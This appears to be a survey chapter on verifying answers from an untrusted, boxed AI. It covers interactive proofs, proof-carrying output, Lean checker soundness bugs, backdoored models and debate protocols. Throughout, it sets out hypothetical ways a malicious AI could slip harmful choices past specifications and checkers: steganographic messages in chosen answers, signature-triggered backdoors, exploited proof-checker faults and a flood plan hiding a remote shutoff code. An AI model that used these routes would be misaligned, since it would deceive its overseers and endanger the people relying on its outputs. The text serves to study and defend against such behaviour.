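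These results save computing time, but they give operators little reason to use a dangerous AI. People already have good algorithms for linear programs and for sums of three numbers. Operators want help with problems they can't solve, and for those the amount of work needed to prove a "no" is much harder to control.

### How much work the AI has to do

In the original sum-check protocol, the prover has to work through essentially every assignment of the formula. No AI could do this for 300 letters, even if it knew that the formula was unsatisfiable.

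For example, suppose a formula contains the brackets (P) and (not P), along with many brackets about 299 other letters. The formula clearly has no satisfying assignment. But if P comes first, the honest prover's first message is X(1 − X) × N, where N is the number of ways to satisfy all the other brackets. The prover therefore has to compute N, which may be far harder than anything the operators asked.

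Couillard and colleagues based the prover on a practical solver that uses *binary decision diagrams*, which save space by storing repeated parts of a truth table only once. The solver's intermediate diagrams already contain the polynomials the prover needs, so proving the result takes only a constant factor more time than finding it. The verifier's running time was negligible in their tests. The method fails on formulas whose diagrams grow too large.

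Later work moved to resolution, which is closer to how many solvers prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) gives a protocol for an older form of resolution that tends to produce very long proofs. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to any resolution proof. They tested it on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 letters, and all but 16 finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about a thousand times faster than a program that read the whole proof. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver had needed to find the proof.

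A factor of 150 might be acceptable for an important question, but the work still grows with the length of the resolution proof, which may be exponential in the length of the formula. An AI that knew a short argument of another kind would have to turn it into resolution steps or use a protocol that people had designed for that kind of argument.

The newer system also needs two provers that can't communicate while the verifier questions them. Czerner and colleagues warn that the system gives safety but not security, because the verifier can't confirm that the provers are separate. Operators of a boxed AI are in a somewhat better position, since they build the boxes and already depend on them to block every other channel. The guarantee holds even if the two AIs can predict each other, because it covers every pair of strategies, including those agreed on beforehand, as long as neither AI learns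 what the verifier asked the other.

The tests left out one part of the protocol, a check that the prover's replies all come from an object of the right type. Czerner and colleagues consider this omission reasonable if people can read the solver's code. Operators using an untrusted AI would have to put the check back, which adds to the provers' work.

Cryptographers have developed much shorter proofs, called *arguments*, but these are only computationally sound, meaning that a prover with enough computing power could prove something false (ZKProof 2020). The sum-check bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so operators who don't know what their AI can do have a good reason to accept longer proofs.

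### The first answer that exists and the first the AI can find

Even an efficient protocol can't help an AI that doesn't know whether its answer is canonical. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a reader suggested getting the whole answer with one question. The AI would submit a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists, and the filter would print only the solution. This is close to a pseudo-deterministic proof, but the AI could still choose among solutions of the same length.

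Christiano replied that he wanted to assume the AI was smart but not omniscient. He expected a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis given a hundred years, but he very much doubted they could find the shortest proof, let alone show that it was the shortest. An AI far more capable than those people might be in the same position.

Other readers pointed out that the shortest proof can always be found in principle, by checking every shorter string. One of them added that this is completely impractical for more than about 2^70 strings. Showing that a ten-million-bit proof is the shortest would require ruling out almost 2^10,000,000 shorter strings. There may be a cleverer way to show that no shorter proof exists, but nobody has a reason to expect one for a typical theorem.

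The original scheme did not face this difficulty because it asked only for the first answer that the AI could find. That answer depends on the AI's honesty about what it can find, which no proof of the kind described here can establish. The AI might prove that its program ran for ten minutes and submitted nothing, but that would also be true if it had found a certificate and withheld it.

For many problems, the operators therefore have to choose between an answer they can get and one they can trust to be canonical. An AI that has proved the Riemann hypothesis could let people read its proof, but it would have chosen that proof from among the valid ones. If the operators insist on the first of all valid proofs, they will probably receive nothing, even from an AI that is trying to help.

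They have a better chance with problems small enough for the AI to settle completely. For example, an engineer might want the smallest circuit that does a particular job, with a few hundred variables describing the design. The AI would have to rule out smaller circuits anyway, and proving that the design comes first among circuits of its size adds another claim of the same type.

The operators could also define the canonical answer as the output of a particular search program of their own. Goemans and colleagues note how close canonical proofs are to *delegation*, in which a powerful computer carries out a long calculation and proves that it did so correctly. The AI would have no free choice, because the operators' program determines the answer. But unless the AI knew a shortcut, it would have to run that program in full, and the operators would be using it for its computing power rather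 than its intelligence.

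## Writing a specification that no harmful answer meets

If the operators can't get a canonical answer, they can let the AI choose but write a specification so strict that every valid answer is safe. The AI's choice then doesn't matter, however many bits it contains. The AI also has less to prove, because it only has to show that its own answer meets the specification, without ruling out others.

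The hard part is then writing the specification. If its writers forget a condition, a randomly chosen answer that meets the specification may still be safe, but an untrusted AI will look for the harmful answers that the mistake allows.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1997 to let people run programs from sources they don't trust. As *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) summarises it, the untrusted producer must supply a proof that the code satisfies the consumer's safety policy. The consumer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

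For example, the policy might forbid a program from reading memory outside a list of 100 items, numbered 0 to 99. If the program reads item i, the proof must show that i is between 0 and 99 at that point. This is easy to prove if the program checks i just before reading. If some input could make i equal 100, no valid proof exists, whatever the producer's skill or motives.

The consumer doesn't have to work out whether an arbitrary program ever breaks such a rule, which can be very hard. Instead, the producer must write the program so that it can be proved to follow the rule. The consumer may reject some safe programs that lack a proof, but the only loss is that they can't use those programs.

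The consumer needs a specification of the program's results as well as a safety policy, because the policy doesn't describe what the program is for. A program could read only the permitted memory and still calculate the wrong dose of a drug.

### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to an AI's individual answers. In *proof-carrying output*, a named authority publishes a condition φ that a program can always decide. A pair of signed inputs x and output y complies if and only if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI must supply y with a machine-checkable proof that the pair complies.

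They demonstrate the method on tax calculations, the behaviour of self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. A simplified tax rule shows how it works. Suppose the authority charges 20% of income above 10,000, after deducting gifts to charity up to a limit of 2,000:

φ(x, y) = 1 if and only if y = 0.2 × (income − 10,000 − the smaller of gifts and 2,000).

Ana's employer signs a statement that she earned 42,000, and a charity signs a receipt for 3,000. The AI returns a tax bill of 6,000. Its proof shows that the deduction for gifts is 2,000, that this leaves 30,000 to tax, and that 20% of 30,000 is 6,000. If the AI deducted the whole gift, it would return 5,800, but it could not prove that this bill complies with the specification.

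Each set of inputs has only one valid tax bill, so the AI cannot choose the number. But suppose the law also lets a married couple divide a joint deduction of 10,000 between them in any whole amounts. The AI can then choose among 10,001 divisions, which gives it about 13 bits of free choice. If both spouses pay the same rate, every division produces the same total tax, but Ana pays 1,000 more if her husband gets the whole deduction than if they split it evenly. The authority can prevent this by requiring an even split, but only if somebody foresees the problem.

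Before acting on an output, the user records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment covers the question, specification, output, proof, time and checker version. It hides these contents until an audit but prevents the user from changing them. Hiding the proof also keeps the AI from using it to carry a message. To keep that protection, auditors would have to run a checker on the proof instead of reading it.

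Avni and colleagues exclude three matters from what the method can guarantee:

- **Free-form prose.** The AI could add a letter explaining Ana's tax bill, but nobody can write a φ that tests whether the letter is misleading.
- **Authenticity of the inputs.** If the charity's receipt is a forgery, Ana owes 6,400, but the proof for 6,000 still passes. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) warns that a verified computation on wrong inputs can certify a wrong conclusion "with mathematical precision".
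- **Correctness of the specification.** If the authority forgets the limit on gifts, 5,800 becomes the only bill that passes.

These exclusions matter more with an untrusted AI than with ordinary software, because an AI that collects the documents or helps draft φ can influence the result before anyone asks for a proof.

### When a checker accepts a false proof

All these methods also need a correct checker, and in 2026 a widely used one accepted a false proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its *kernel*, a small part of the software, determines whether a proof is valid.

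On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and the kernel accepted the disproof. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of his report.

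*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel built a simplified version of certain definitions and checked that instead. The simplified version left out some parts of the original, so a proof could put something invalid in those parts without the kernel checking it. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda did inspect the part that the kernel missed, but an unrelated fault let the hidden expression through.

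According to a comment under *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar knew about the kernel bug and used it to publicise his company, which uses a verified proof checker. The episode is therefore not evidence that an AI set out to deceive anyone, but it does show that a single submission can get past two checkers with different faults.

The earlier estimate that a proof checker has a one in ten chance of containing an error was for accidental errors. If two checkers each had that chance independently, both would contain an error one time in a hundred. But lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. AI can also help people search for faults. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

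Lean also lets a submission run its own code while Lean processes it, which conflicts with the requirement that a submission can only cause the checker to accept or reject. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault outside the kernel. Operators can reduce this risk by extracting the finished proof as a plain data file and checking it in a separate process. The tool Comparator does this, but according to Lean's release note (2026), the bug behind the Collatz disproof worked even against Comparator.

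Mathematicians used several of these precautions in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for people to check. Dozens of people built the library and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, and independent checkers written in different programming languages then tested it. The developers of Lean and its mathematical library also confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, and declared full confidence in the proof, although *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some further checks were still running on 22 November.

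Experts disagree about whether such precautions will keep working. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion. Max expects this to happen because AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards finding faults in Lean. Thomas expects more bugs but thinks experts will notice the fraud. They can inspect the extracted file in many ways without running the AI's code, and an exploit that gets past the kernel may cause an error elsewhere. For example, writing out the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

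### Behaviour that the specification leaves out

Even a perfect checker tests only what the specification covers. Suppose the specification requires a program to sort any list of numbers in increasing order. A program could sort every list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger. The operators could forbid network access, but the program might still signal a number by taking longer to finish.

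It is safer to run the program in a box that releases only the sorted list, at a fixed time. The specification determines that list completely, so hidden behaviour in a program that meets it cannot affect anything outside the box.

People usually want an AI to write programs whose right output they can't specify so exactly. A bank can't formally define a good loan decision, so it may test a program on past applications. Suppose the program behaves well unless an application contains a particular 128-bit string. Ten thousand tests with random strings would find this *backdoor* with probability below one in 10^34.

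*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that better testing may not help. In one construction, a model's builder hides a check in it for a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can verify. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the output the builder wants. If the customer can only submit inputs and see outputs, finding an input that reveals the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

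A customer who could read the model's code might notice the signature test. But "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also shows, under a different cryptographic assumption, how to plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of model that is undetectable even to someone who has the complete model and its training data. The builder tampers with the random numbers used in training, but they still look random to anyone without the secret. The agent that made a string with SHA-256 used the same kind of trick.

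The theorem limits what customers can discover after they receive a model. They can still demand a proof of good behaviour beforehand, as with proof-carrying code, if they can define good behaviour formally. They could also demand a proof with each output. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* describes training models to prove their outputs correct to a verifier. The guarantee against false proofs holds for every input, so even a model with a backdoor couldn't get a wrong output accepted. But the bank cannot use either method, because it has no formal condition for a good decision.

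### Comparing a model with a trusted source

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* studies what people can do if they have no such condition but have a trusted source of correct answers, such as a human expert or a slow system of people and AI. They want an untrusted AI to build a cheaper model that imitates the trusted source, a process called distillation. The model could give a catastrophic answer to a single question, such as falsely assuring people that a new type of nuclear weapon won't ignite the atmosphere.

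The post turns this into a game:

1. Nature picks the trusted function g and a random input x*, which the people don't know.
2. The AI, which has unlimited computing power, builds a model f.
3. The people examine f, ask for the value of g on inputs of their choice, and question the AI.
4. They then put f to use and can no longer consult g. For each input, they either accept the output of f or flag it, after a short exchange with the AI.

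To win, the people must flag x* whenever f(x*) differs from g(x*). They must also flag at most 1% of inputs if f equals g and the AI has been honest throughout, because a system that rejects almost everything would be useless.

The theorem assumes that g belongs to a known family of functions, because nothing could be inferred about new inputs if g could be any function. Each function in the family has an n²-bit description that a program can evaluate in polynomial time. Under this assumption, the people can win with high probability once n is large enough. Human values may be too complicated for such a family, but the post suggests that "act acceptably" could have a much simpler description.

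The proof starts by eliminating candidate functions that disagree with g. Suppose descriptions are 10,000 bits long, and the people ask for the value of g on seven million random inputs. A candidate that differs from g on at least 0.1% of inputs agrees with g on all seven million with probability at most 0.999^7,000,000. There are 2^10,000 candidates, so the chance that any such candidate survives is below one in 10^31.

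The people can't list the survivors, but they know that each one disagrees with g on less than 0.1% of inputs. So on at least 99% of inputs, more than 90% of the survivors agree with g, since otherwise the average disagreement would exceed 0.1%. For each new input x, the people therefore ask the AI to prove that a large share of survivors give the same output as f. If it can't, they flag x.

If f equals g, an honest AI can supply this proof for at least 99% of inputs. If f is wrong at x*, more than 90% of survivors almost certainly agree with g there, because x* is random. Fewer than 10% then agree with f, so the AI can't prove that a large share does, and the people flag x*.

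To prove how large the share is, the AI must first give an interactive proof of the total number of survivors. Otherwise, it could understate the total to make a small group look large. The people then add random constraints, as in the method for isolating one valid answer, until about one survivor remains on average. If 90% of the survivors agree with f, the chance that at least one of those meets the constraints is at least 49%. If only 10% agree, the chance is at most 10%. The AI has to produce a survivor that agrees with f and meets the constraints, which a program can check. The people repeat this with new constraints to tell the two cases apart.

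With this method, the people don't have to find a backdoor inside f, because they compare each output with the survivors' outputs. But it doesn't overcome the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed. In their theorem the builder chooses which inputs trigger the backdoor, whereas x* is random. An AI that could choose x* might pick one of the rare inputs on which many survivors give a different output from g.

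The post lists improvements the method would need before it could be useful, including letting the AI choose x* and handling more than one bad input. Computing is another problem, because the AI would have to go through all 2^10,000 candidates to count the survivors unless it knew a shortcut. It would also have to supply a proof every time somebody used the model. The people could send all their random choices in advance, so that each proof would need only one message, but they would still depend on the untrusted AI after it had built its replacement.

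### Guaranteed safe AI

Operators who want help in the physical world need a specification that describes the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

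They favor this approach because a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations people try. It also doesn't depend on understanding how the AI thinks. As AI systems improve, they can write longer and harder proofs, while people still need only a simple checker. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) makes a similar case for having neural networks write verified programs instead of using the networks themselves. He reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and said that his verification process needs only 300 lines of Python. The Riemann proof suggests that AI has become much better at writing proofs in Lean since then.

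The main reply is that a proof about a world model guarantees nothing if the model is wrong. Engineers can prove that a car will stop in time if its brakes work and the road has a certain amount of grip, but the proof doesn't apply on ice. Models of a human body or a society leave out far more than a model of a braking car does.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends proofs of this kind as one part of a larger safety case. Engineers could prove what they can about the car's decisions, then add estimates of how often sensors and mechanical parts fail. This is a good defence for ordinary engineering, where nobody is choosing parts to fail at the worst moment, but an untrusted AI has a reason to choose a design that fails in exactly the situation the proof's model leaves out.

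A design that is safe to build may still be unsafe to read, because it can carry a message to its readers. One supporter of the programme has acknowledged that a malicious AI could exploit details the specification leaves open, and hopes that training can discourage it from favouring designs that carry a message. A critic replied that this falls short of the assurance that "guaranteed safe" implies. The critic is right about an untrusted AI, because relying on training to remove the bias would require the operators to assume that the training had worked, which they wanted to avoid.

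### Which useful tasks can people specify?

People have disagreed about how much useful work fits these limits since the first discussions of the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Its critics think it would do little to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems. It could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but they guessed that access to it throughout MIRI's history would have put the institute's work ahead by only a week or a month, because most of that work was thinking up theorems. The oracle would be more useful if it could suggest the theorems itself, but then the AI would again be free to choose what people read.

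The proposal for an IP-oracle, a boxed AI that answers through interactive proofs, is more optimistic. It lists tasks that might help with a *pivotal act*, an action that would prevent later AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Most of these tasks need a specification that people would have to write:

| Task | What a checker could test | What the specification might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a chosen theorem | Each step of a formal proof | Whether the theorem is the one people need |
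| Find a flaw in software | An input that makes the program fail | Other flaws |
| Break a cipher | A key that decrypts a message | What people will do with the key |
| Design software or a chip | A proof that it computes a stated function | Side effects that nobody mentioned |
| Design molecular machines | Whether a simulated machine does its job | Effects on living things and errors in the simulation |
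| Build an AI model that people can understand | Its score on a task and the simplicity of its structure | Whether people really understand it |

According to the proposal, the first four tasks are clearly possible but probably not enough for a pivotal act. Molecular machines would clearly be enough if people could specify them, but the proposal leaves open whether they could. Another suggestion is to ask for AI models with a simple, modular structure. An oracle with no choice among the models couldn't select a malicious one, but a model that scores well on a task may still be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the oracle.

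The tasks that are easiest to specify include several that help attackers. A single input can prove that software has a flaw, and a single key can prove that somebody has broken a cipher. Defenders need to show that software behaves correctly on every possible input, which requires a full specification of how it should behave. In a report on companies that use AI to verify software, Metz (*Cyber Defence*) notes that somebody has to write that specification first, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the program.

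The critics are therefore right that the original oracle would be of limited use for preventing an AI catastrophe, but their argument doesn't show that formal tasks have little value. A verified operating system or a secure messaging program would be worth having even if its specification missed something. For a research plan, a medical recommendation or an explanation of the Riemann proof, people don't know how to write a formal condition that separates good answers from harmful ones, so somebody has to read and judge the answer.

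## Answers that need a human judge

Suppose people ask an untrusted AI for a plan to keep a hospital's electricity on during a flood. No program can decide whether the plan is good, but people can turn that question into yes/no claims, such as "this plan costs less than 10 million" or "this plan has no serious flaw". The AI writes the plan but doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

A claim that a flaw exists is much easier to check than a claim that none does. If a plan puts the backup generators in a basement that floods, a critic only has to point that out. To show that the plan has no serious flaw, the AI would have to rule out every possible flaw, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

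The sum-check protocol can prove a similar claim, that no assignment satisfies a logical formula, but only because the verifier can do arithmetic with the formula. There is no known formula for how people judge a plan. Their judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the verifier can get answers from it but can't see how they are produced. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) note that the theorem IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that may consult an arbitrary black box. They get around this by making two AIs compete.

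### Debate

The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who proposed training AIs to find the flaws in each other's answers. The game has four steps:

1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
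4. That AI wins and the other loses.

Irving and colleagues hope that training the AIs to win will make them honest if lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can settle whether that condition holds in a particular setting.

In one of their examples, the judge wants to know where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this line of argument and doesn't need a list of everything that matters about both places, because an AI with a better reply would have used it. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob only had to give a better answer than Alaska.

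Debate tests the claim that no flaw exists by rewarding somebody for finding one. Treat the judge as a fast program H that outputs 1 if Alice wins. If Alice gives an answer x to a question q, and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can be sure of winning when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

If Bob finds a winning reply whenever there is one, his failure to win shows that no reply refutes x. Further moves deal with flaws in Bob's objections, flaws in Alice's answers to them, and so on. Each move adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in a polynomial number of moves. This assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power and always play optimally.

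The same paper tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest AI took turns choosing the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a digit beforehand, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Each picture has only one right label, so the experiment tested whether debate exposes false answers, but not whether it limits a choice among correct ones.

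### Narrowing a dispute to one point

A judge can settle a dispute about a huge calculation by checking one small piece of it. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and claims 16 primes up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100. Bob says the first count is wrong. Alice then claims 9 primes up to 25 and 7 from 26 to 50, and Bob disputes the second count. After at most seven splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 49 is prime. The judge sees that 49 is 7 × 7, and Bob wins. For a range of 2^300 numbers, 300 splits are enough.

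The same approach can work for text. If an answer is too long for the judge to read, the AIs reveal only the parts they disagree about. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree only about one inference. Alice can't keep moving on to other lemmas, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy that the judge may not know what the words in that inference mean.

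Showing the judge only parts of an answer also protects the judge. If Bob writes a harmful answer, Alice can warn about it while most of it stays hidden. Bob could still try to manipulate the judge through the debate itself, but Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to do this, and Alice could win by pointing out the attempt. These protections no longer apply once people start using the winning answer.

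### Debates that an honest AI can afford to win

To catch Alice's lie about the primes, Bob has to know how many there are in each half of the range. No real AI could count the primes in a range of 2^300 numbers. The original theorem therefore allows debates that an honest debater can win only with an impossible amount of computing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *doubly-efficient* debates, in which the honest AI does little more work than it needs to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

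The theorem for this version covers any yes/no question that a fixed procedure can settle in T steps, where some steps may ask for a human judgement. The honest AI needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of T. The theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, and that the AIs and the judge can question separate copies of each AI that can't communicate with each other (*cross-examination*).

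People often disagree, so a second theorem treats each judgement as random. For example, a researcher might want to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the published studies and estimates that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the operators ask human raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

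Small errors in thousands of such estimates could add up, so the procedure must be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. An average over many answers meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd does not, because changing any one answer reverses the result. With this condition and cross-examination, the honest AI wins at least 3/5 of the time. The debate uses on the order of K² human judgements, and the honest AI takes on the order of K²T log T steps. Repeating the debate makes the outcome more reliable.

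The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so a practical version would need far smaller constants. The theorem also uses human judgement as the standard of truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if judges are systematically wrong about some questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes by the person checking, but its guarantees require the operators to supply an upper bound on how often those mistakes happen.

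In another version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice proposes the answer herself, then defends it. Both theorems carry over if people could check her whole argument given enough time. They establish that the answer is valid, but Alice can still choose any answer that would survive the debate. She also announces her answer at the start, so the judge can read it and any message it carries. Hiding the answer would prevent this, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about hiding answers to debates in which the honest opponent is efficient.

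### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out a complete argument can take a great deal of work. A debate that spells out only the disputed parts takes less, but a dishonest AI can exploit it with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a mistake that neither AI can find.

For example, let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Bob can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to narrow down where the factor lies. Doing this in every round until the debate ends would mean factoring x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently, so he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

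*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob be unsure where the mistake is. He can say that x is certainly not prime and give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't expect to gain much.

The full protocol works as follows:

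1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false is for the smaller claims. Alice gains points if these new estimates show that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she said, and loses points if they show the opposite.
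4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After d levels, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can win under two assumptions. She must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and her argument must be *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. If each assumption holds for a fraction 1 − γ of questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, whatever Bob does.

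The guarantee against a dishonest Alice needs neither assumption. For any strategy she uses, some Bob can limit her average score to

(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob needs on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η² steps for questions of length n, and may consult Alice's strategy at each step. A second theorem covers games in which Alice commits to a strategy before Bob replies. If both assumptions hold on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and both AIs play close enough to their best, Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

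A majority of studies can give a stable argument. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of a point. Bob therefore has to make η smaller than that, and his work grows with 1/η².

If the conclusion needs all q smaller claims to be true, ρ equals q, and the protocol loses much of its advantage over checking everything. The claim "This plan has no serious flaw" often depends on such an argument, because one bad step can ruin a plan. When an argument is too fragile, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct, which is safe but unhelpful. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

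### One AI and a few human judgements

Debate also needs two AIs of similar ability, and one of them has to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study when a single AI can prove a result that depends on human judgement. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work for every such result. If changing one judgement can reverse the result, the verifier has to check every judgement.

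The main assumption in *How to Avoid Debate* is that the procedure is *ε-robust*, meaning that for every input, the result stays the same if up to a share ε of the human answers change. Suppose 10,000 people vote on each plan, and every plan gets either at least 60% or at most 40% support. To pass off an unpopular plan as popular, the AI would have to falsify more than a tenth of the votes. If the verifier asked 100 random voters how they had voted, the chance of finding no false votes would be about 0.003%.

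The general protocol also has to deal with procedures that do more than count votes:

1. The AI draws up a list of every question that the procedure asks people, with their answers.
2. It gives an interactive proof that this list leads to the claimed result. The verifier only has to look at a few entries.
3. The AI reveals those entries, and the verifier asks people the same questions and compares the answers.
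4. The AI proves that these were the questions the procedure would have asked.

If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier needs on the order of σ/ε human judgements, and a false claim passes with probability at most 2^-σ. If the questions come in d levels, each depending on the answers before it, the number of judgements grows by about a factor of d. The AI must then send a short checksum of each level at the start, so that it can't change its list during the proof. These two guarantees hold even if the AI has unlimited computing power, but they require the procedure to have a short, regular description. Chen and colleagues also give a version with a constant number of rounds and about 1/ε judgements, but it is sound only against an AI with limited computing power.

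The paper's last theorem replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that the black box is a low-degree polynomial. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier tests whether they match at one random point. A false list of answers would almost certainly fail, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. The verifier consults the black box only once, but this result, too, is only computationally sound. People can turn a database into such a polynomial, but nobody has shown that human judgement is a low-degree polynomial, and a person can't answer a question that lies at a random point between two others.

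Requiring robustness is reasonable for a vote, but it excludes many claims that a plan has no serious flaw. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps and should fail if judges find one bad step. One changed answer can reverse the result, so the verifier has to ask about essentially every step. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority. If 101 people are available to judge each step, there are about a million possible answers, and 51 of them must change to reverse the result. The verifier then needs on the order of 20,000 judgements, far fewer than a million but more than the 10,000 needed to ask one person about each step.

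### Two valid answers

In all these methods, an AI still writes the plan. Suppose that four plans would keep the hospital's power on through a five-day flood for less than 10 million, and that judges prefer cheaper plans:

| Plan | Cost | Who can shut the power off remotely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Batteries with controller A | 8 million | Nobody |
| 2. Batteries with controller B | 8 million | Anyone with a secret code |
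| 3. Generators with controller A | 9 million | Nobody |
| 4. Generators with controller B | 9 million | Anyone with a secret code |

Alice knows the code and offers plan 2. Bob doesn't know the code exists and offers plan 3. He objects that Alice's batteries will run out on the fourth day. She points to the page that lists enough batteries for six days, and the judge checks the sum. Alice then points out that Bob's plan costs a million more, which he can't deny. The judge concludes that both plans meet the written requirements and that Alice's is cheaper.

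Both conclusions are true, but plan 1 would have won in the same way, and Alice chose plan 2 because of the code. Without a rival, she could have offered any of the four plans, so she would have had two bits of free choice. A rival who offers batteries whenever she offers generators limits her to plans 1 and 2. That leaves her one bit of free choice, and that bit determines whether she can shut off the hospital's power.

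The judge could also ask whether Alice selected her plan for a hidden purpose. But an honest AI that knew nothing about the code might have offered the same plan, so the judge couldn't tell from the plan's text. If Bob learned the code, he could prove that plan 2 has a serious flaw, and Alice would lose. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each AI see the other's earlier internal activity, which might reveal the code to Bob if he could interpret it.

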